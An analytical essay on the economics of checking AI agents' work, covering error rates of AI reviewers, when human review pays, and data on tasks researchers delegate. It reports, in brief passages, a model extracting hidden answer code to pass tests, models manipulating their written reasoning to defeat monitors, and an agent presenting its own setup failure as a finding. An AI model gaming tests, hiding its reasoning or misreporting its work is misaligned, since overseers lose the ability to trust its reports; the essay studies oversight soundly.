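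In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Some of those bugs had gone undetected for years. The proofs build on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests whether libraries crash when given huge numbers of generated inputs. A proof covers every input up to a set size, not just the ones tried in a test.

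EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points and any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs hold within a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor, so a version compiled for another processor needs its own proof.

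The proofs also don't show that the libraries give correct results. A library for opening photographs could show every picture upside down without crashing. Suppose a third of the first agent's errors in the running example were crashes that these proofs rule out. The proofs would prevent 20 errors per 100 outputs and be worth up to $400 per output. The other 40 errors would remain, so the firm would still have reason to pay for a review.

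### AI models as reviewers

The remaining errors include logic bugs, where a program breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave. Automatic tools rarely detect them because nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using AI models to look for such bugs and found that the simplest worked best.

The largest published results for AI bug finding concern security. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security experts, mostly from outside firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. They confirmed 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) as high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones.

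Severity ratings matter because they determine which findings people check first. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the model's rating was wrong for 14 of 27 findings, and too high for 13 of those 14. Checking the other 4,450 findings rated high or critical would cost about $670,000 at $150 each. These figures don't show what share of vulnerabilities the model finds, because nobody knows how many it missed.

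Studies in which the right answers are known can measure what AI judges miss. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, they accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. Asking more judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight. A majority vote of nine judgements raised the acceptance of correct answers to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones to 53%. Voting worked better on hard science questions, where it reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

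Iyengar also analysed an AI reviewer of code changes. Given a correct and a wrong change for the same issue, it scored the correct one higher about 75% of the time. When it rejected every change that scored below 0.5, the share of issues resolved in one attempt fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, so it rejected almost a quarter of the correct changes. Iyengar counts this as a loss because, in his measure, a wrong change is no worse than submitting nothing. If a good change is worth $200 and an error costs $2,000, catching just over 1% of the wrong changes would make up for the correct ones rejected.

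An AI reviewer may also overlook the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. In the customer service test by Zhang and colleagues, a model that judged its own work missed 39% of its errors. Using a different model as the reviewer may help less than expected. Iyengar found that two models from different companies, Llama and Gemma, mostly failed on the same mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. However, Iyengar's result is about solving problems, and a model may be able to recognise a mistake in a solution it couldn't have written.

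The running example shows how much shared mistakes can matter. The table uses the rates for a single AI judge on mathematics problems, which may not hold for code, and assumes that each AI check costs $1. The human reviewer costs $150, catches 55% of errors and never rejects good work.

| Check on the first agent's 100 outputs | Profit |
| --- | --- |
| Human reviewer only | $38,600 |
| AI reviewer only | $39,200 |
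| AI first, then a human on what passes, with independent mistakes | $62,500 |
| The same, but the AI catches only errors the human would also catch | $35,900 |

The AI reviewer alone does about as well as the human, because its lower price makes up for rejecting 7% of the good outputs and catching slightly fewer errors. Using both adds almost $24,000 if their mistakes are independent. If the AI catches only errors that the human would have caught anyway, adding it loses money because the firm saves about $4,900 on human checks but throws away $7,400 worth of good work.

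A firm can measure how much a human reviewer's misses overlap with an AI reviewer's by giving both the same planted errors. If the human misses 45% and the AI misses 51%, and their mistakes are independent, about 23% of the errors will get past both. If close to 45% get past both, the AI is catching almost nothing that the human missed.

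## Does oversight cost less or more as agents improve?

Better agents make fewer errors, so each check prevents less loss. But people also give better agents longer tasks and more authority, which can make errors more costly and harder to find. Whether oversight becomes cheaper depends on which change is faster.

### The running example with a better agent

Suppose the firm replaces its first agent with one that is wrong only 5% of the time. Out of 100 outputs, two are still large wins, 93 are ordinary successes and five are wrong. A $150 check that catches every error is worthwhile only if more than 7.5% of outputs are wrong, so under Deming's rule the firm should stop checking. It makes $108,600 if it checks nothing and $103,600 if it checks everything, because the checks cost $15,000 and prevent only $10,000 of losses.

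Pleased with the results, the firm lets the agent release its changes directly to customers. The agent is as accurate as before, but the average error now costs $20,000. The threshold therefore falls to 0.75%, and checking is worthwhile again. The firm still makes $103,600 if it checks everything, but only $18,600 if it doesn't.

False rejections also matter more when the error rate is lower. With the first agent, the gain from catching another percentage point of errors was about equal to the loss from rejecting another percentage point of good outputs. With the new agent and $2,000 errors, the gain is $100 per 100 outputs and the loss is $1,186. Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect). If the detection rate halves, the threshold for checking doubles.

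Before the firm stops checking, it needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 7.5%, it needs about 40 outputs in a row without an error, which cost $6,000 to check. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.75%, it needs about 400, which cost $60,000 to check. An agent with a 5% error rate is below the 7.5% threshold, but it would produce 40 correct outputs in a row only 13% of the time, so the firm would usually need a longer record. The firm may also have to start again when the developer updates the model.

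The table below covers the firm's original agents and six later generations, each making half as many errors as the one before. The firm either pays for a perfect check or accepts the average loss from errors, whichever is cheaper. The last three columns show what that costs per output.

| New generations | Error rate | Nothing else changes | Loss per error doubles each time | Loss doubles and checks cost 50% more each time |
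| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| 2 | 15% | $150 | $150 | $338 |
| 4 | 3.75% | $75 | $150 | $759 |
| 6 | 0.94% | $19 | $150 | $1,200 |

If only the error rate changes, the firm's oversight cost stays the same until the error rate falls below 7.5%, then halves with each generation. If the loss from an error also doubles each generation, an unchecked output still loses $1,200 on average, so the firm keeps paying $150 to check it. If checks become more expensive too, then by the sixth generation a single error costs $128,000, but a check costs more than the average loss of $1,200, so the firm stops checking.

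Oversight can cost more per output and still take a smaller share of the value. If the value of an ordinary success also doubles with each generation, it grows from $200 to $12,800 after six. Even where the cost of oversight rises from $150 to $1,200, its share of that value falls from 75% to 9%.

### A theory of scarce checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that agents will increasingly do work that people can't afford to check. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work.) In their model, the cost to automate a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time, human experience and how long feedback takes. They use the term "measurability gap" for the difference between what agents can do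 and what people can afford to verify.

Suppose an agent's work on a task costs $400 and that cost halves every year, while checking the work always costs $150. Over three years, the total falls from $550 to $200, and the check's share of it rises from 27% to 75%. The total can never fall below $150.

Catalini and colleagues sort work into four zones.

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
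| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A program that sorts a list belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, and an agent's ten-year forecast belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone.

In their model, firms move into the Runaway Risk Zone because they profit from using unverified work. Suppose the firm's new agent is wrong 5% of the time and each error does $20,000 of damage, but the firm bears only $2,000 of it. Skipping the check leaves the firm $50 better off per output, but causes a net loss of $850 once everyone's losses are counted. Catalini and colleagues call this hidden cost to others a "Trojan Horse" externality. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for such damage, and in this example a firm that had to pay the full $20,000 would check.

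They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so a firm that automates those tasks trains fewer future experts. Senior staff meanwhile turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them. A little evidence supports the concern about juniors. In Anthropic's trial with 52 developers, those who handed their coding to an AI assistant understood less of it afterwards. But the trial was short, and nobody knows yet how handing over coding affects a developer's judgement ten years later.

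### Does checking have to take human time?

Checking will become the main cost if it gets cheaper more slowly than the agent's work does. It will put a hard limit on the gains only if it stops getting cheaper at some point, and that is a harder claim to defend. If the $150 check in the example above became 20% cheaper each year, it would cost about $49 after five years, and the agent's work would cost $12.50. The check would then make up 80% of the total, but the total would have fallen by almost 90%.

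Some checking no longer depends on human time. Lean can check a proof of any length without a human reader, although people still have to make sure that the statement it proves is the right one. People can also check a sample of outputs. If each check costs $150, checking one output in 20 costs an average of $7.50 per output. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools for monitoring agents and for making human checkers more effective, so even they don't treat the cost of verification as fixed.

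Their stronger point may be that adding reviewers, human or automatic, does little to speed up feedback when results take a long time to appear. For example, a faster reviewer can't find out sooner whether a medicine has side effects after five years.

Catalini and colleagues derive the widening gap from theory, and their summary of the results gives no measured values for either cost. To calibrate the model, somebody would need to record for several years how long people take to check the same kind of output and how many errors they catch. The available records are hard to interpret without error counts. For example, the drop in review comments on open-source AI research could mean that checking takes less effort or that people are doing less of it.

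The opposing view is that AI can do much of the checking and that more reliable agents need less of it. The running example partly supports this view. The table uses the $1 AI judge from the previous section, which catches 49% of errors and rejects 7% of good outputs, and assumes that a person's check is perfect. It shows the profits on 100 outputs from the agent that is wrong 5% of the time.

| Check | Errors cost $2,000 | Errors cost $20,000 |
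| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $108,600 | $18,600 |
| AI judge only | $105,100 | $59,200 |
| AI judge, then a person checks what it flags | $112,000 | $66,100 |
| A person checks everything | $103,600 | $103,600 |

When errors cost $2,000, the best choice is to have a person check only the outputs that the AI judge flags, about nine in 100, which cuts review time by 91%. At that error cost, checking everything by hand loses money, and so does letting the AI judge discard work. When errors cost $20,000, the AI judge misses too many of them, and the firm should go back to having a person check everything.

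Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. The table is less vulnerable to this than some arrangements, since the judge's 49% catch rate already reflects any shared blind spots. But the firm would get into trouble if it took that rate from one kind of work and relied on it for another.

Better agents can also defeat the checks on their work. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A firm that relied on tests alone would count that output as a success.

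Some companies also monitor AI models by reading the reasoning the models write out while they work. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that this method is becoming less reliable too, since advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without any. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. This fits Catalini and colleagues' view that oversight is the scarce resource, but for a different reason, which is that a cheap automatic check gets worse as the models improve.

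### How success falls with task length

An agent that is reliable on short tasks may be unreliable on long ones. METR measures a task's length by how long a person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds with a given probability. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%.

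If the agent had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, the figure for 50% would imply a success rate of about 88% on a 25-minute task. The actual rate was 80%, so GPT-5 failed on short tasks more often than this simple model predicts. A curve that fits both points is

odds of success = (137/h)^0.81,

where h is the length of the task in minutes and the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It can be used to estimate how long a task the firm could leave unchecked.

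| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 92.5% (errors cost $2,000) | about 6 minutes |
| 99.25% (errors cost $20,000) | about 20 seconds |

The last two rows are rough estimates because they extend the curve well beyond the two known points. Some failures on very short tasks may also come from faulty tests. Still, the length of task an agent can complete half the time is a poor guide to the length people can safely leave unchecked.

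These lengths have grown quickly. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the length of task agents complete half the time doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. If the shape of the curve stayed the same, agents would need about 20 months at the 2025 pace to go from completing a given task half the time to completing it 92.5% of the time. But if a person gave agents tasks twice as long every 135 days, the success rate would not improve, and the errors would occur in larger pieces of work.

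People seem to be delegating longer tasks. A blog post, *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, reports that among individual users, the share of tasks that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) also describes a shift from short exchanges to long, delegated tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from a broad request under human supervision. Anthropic based the figure partly on Claude's own ratings, so it is less reliable than a count by independent judges.

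Newer models are certainly more capable than GPT-5, but it has become harder to say by how much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's (2026) review found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. If agents improve fastest where their work is easy to verify, the average cost of checking a given kind of work may fall slowly, because agents improve last at the work that is hardest to check.

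### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of those tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Delegated work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
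| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From 1 August to 18 October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

For a three-hour task that someone would otherwise do by hand, the break-even formula allows 41 minutes of oversight at a 23% success rate and 83 minutes at 46%. For a six-hour task, the limit rises from 47 minutes to 126. Agents could therefore save time on more tasks in October than in March, even though most attempts still failed or needed help. These limits ignore the agent's running time and assume that a failed attempt is worthless.

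None of these rates would justify skipping the checks in the running example. Even for monitoring, 21% of the tasks didn't succeed unaided, nearly three times the 7.5% threshold. If all of those tasks produced wrong outputs, a $150 check that caught every error would be worthwhile whenever a missed error cost more than about $710. A researcher may have rescued some of these tasks partway through, in which case the 21% overstates the share of finished outputs that were wrong. But the time spent rescuing them is also part of the oversight cost.

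Monitoring a training run is a kind of oversight, so the 79% is some of the best evidence that agents can take over that work. The figure would be more useful with separate counts of missed problems and false alarms, because a false alarm may take ten minutes of a researcher's time, while a missed fault could waste days of computing.

Computing was expensive as well. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. At the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers, agents would have to save 16 hours of work a day to cover that. At $500 an hour, which may be closer to the cost of an OpenAI researcher, they would have to save about five. OpenAI's actual computing costs are presumably lower.

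The researchers seem to think the agents are worth it. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this respondent believes agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. METR's first trial is a reason to be cautious about such beliefs. According to The Rundown AI, researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement in interviews and complained about "AI slop".

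The time available for checking each hour of an agent's work has shrunk. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August. By October, the average was 5.7 per researcher. A researcher who did nothing but check agents' work would have had about 19 minutes for each agent-hour in August and 11 in October. Agents spend some of their time waiting, so not every hour produces something to check.

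### Did the agents improve or the choice of tasks?

OpenAI cautions that its success rates don't isolate changes in capability, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. For example, suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve code for running models. If researchers first gave it only the coding tasks and later made monitoring 39% of its work, its overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46%, even though the agent hadn't improved.

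That is an extreme case, and better agents surely explain part of the real increase. But the September report found that researchers' use of agents for monitoring had grown notably between January and August, so the change in tasks may have raised the success rate somewhat. The gain still has value, because a firm that learns what its agent is good at earns more from it and wastes fewer checks, as the firm in the running example did when it sorted routine changes from unfamiliar ones.

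Delegating longer tasks has the opposite effect. Suppose 80% of the tasks in March took two to four hours and the rest took four to eight, and by October the shares had reversed. The overall success rate would have risen from 21% to 37%. If the mix had stayed the same, it would have reached 44%. The shift to longer tasks makes the improvement look almost a third smaller, so a manager who looked only at the overall rate would underestimate how much less oversight the shorter tasks now need.

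The September report also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the same was true in October and 30% of tasks were uncertain, the true success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Uncertain tasks are probably also the hardest for people to check, so leaving them out makes verification look easier than it is.

Over the first seven months of the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved at least one human intervention. Someone had to notice that the agent needed help, so a firm's budget for such tasks has to cover supervision while the agent works as well as checking at the end.

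### Epoch AI's own work

A test with a fixed set of tasks and a human standard avoids some of these problems. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on work that Epoch AI does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded each output against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

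Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

A high average score can therefore save less work than expected. Suppose an output must meet 20 requirements, and the agent has the same independent chance of meeting each. At 65% per requirement, it almost never meets all 20. At 95% it meets them all 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. The reviewer has to check all 20 in every case, because nobody knows which ones the agent missed. Real requirements are not independent, and some matter less than others, but the example helps explain why the need for checking can stay high for a long time and then fall quickly.

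In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A firm therefore can't assume that a model with the best benchmark scores will produce work that needs no correction.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Some charts are still bad, but a person can usually spot one in seconds and ask for another, so Epoch didn't have to wait for a near-zero error rate before doing so. Removing the task also lowers the average score. If the other five categories averaged 65%, a score of 100% on the chart task would raise the average to about 71%.
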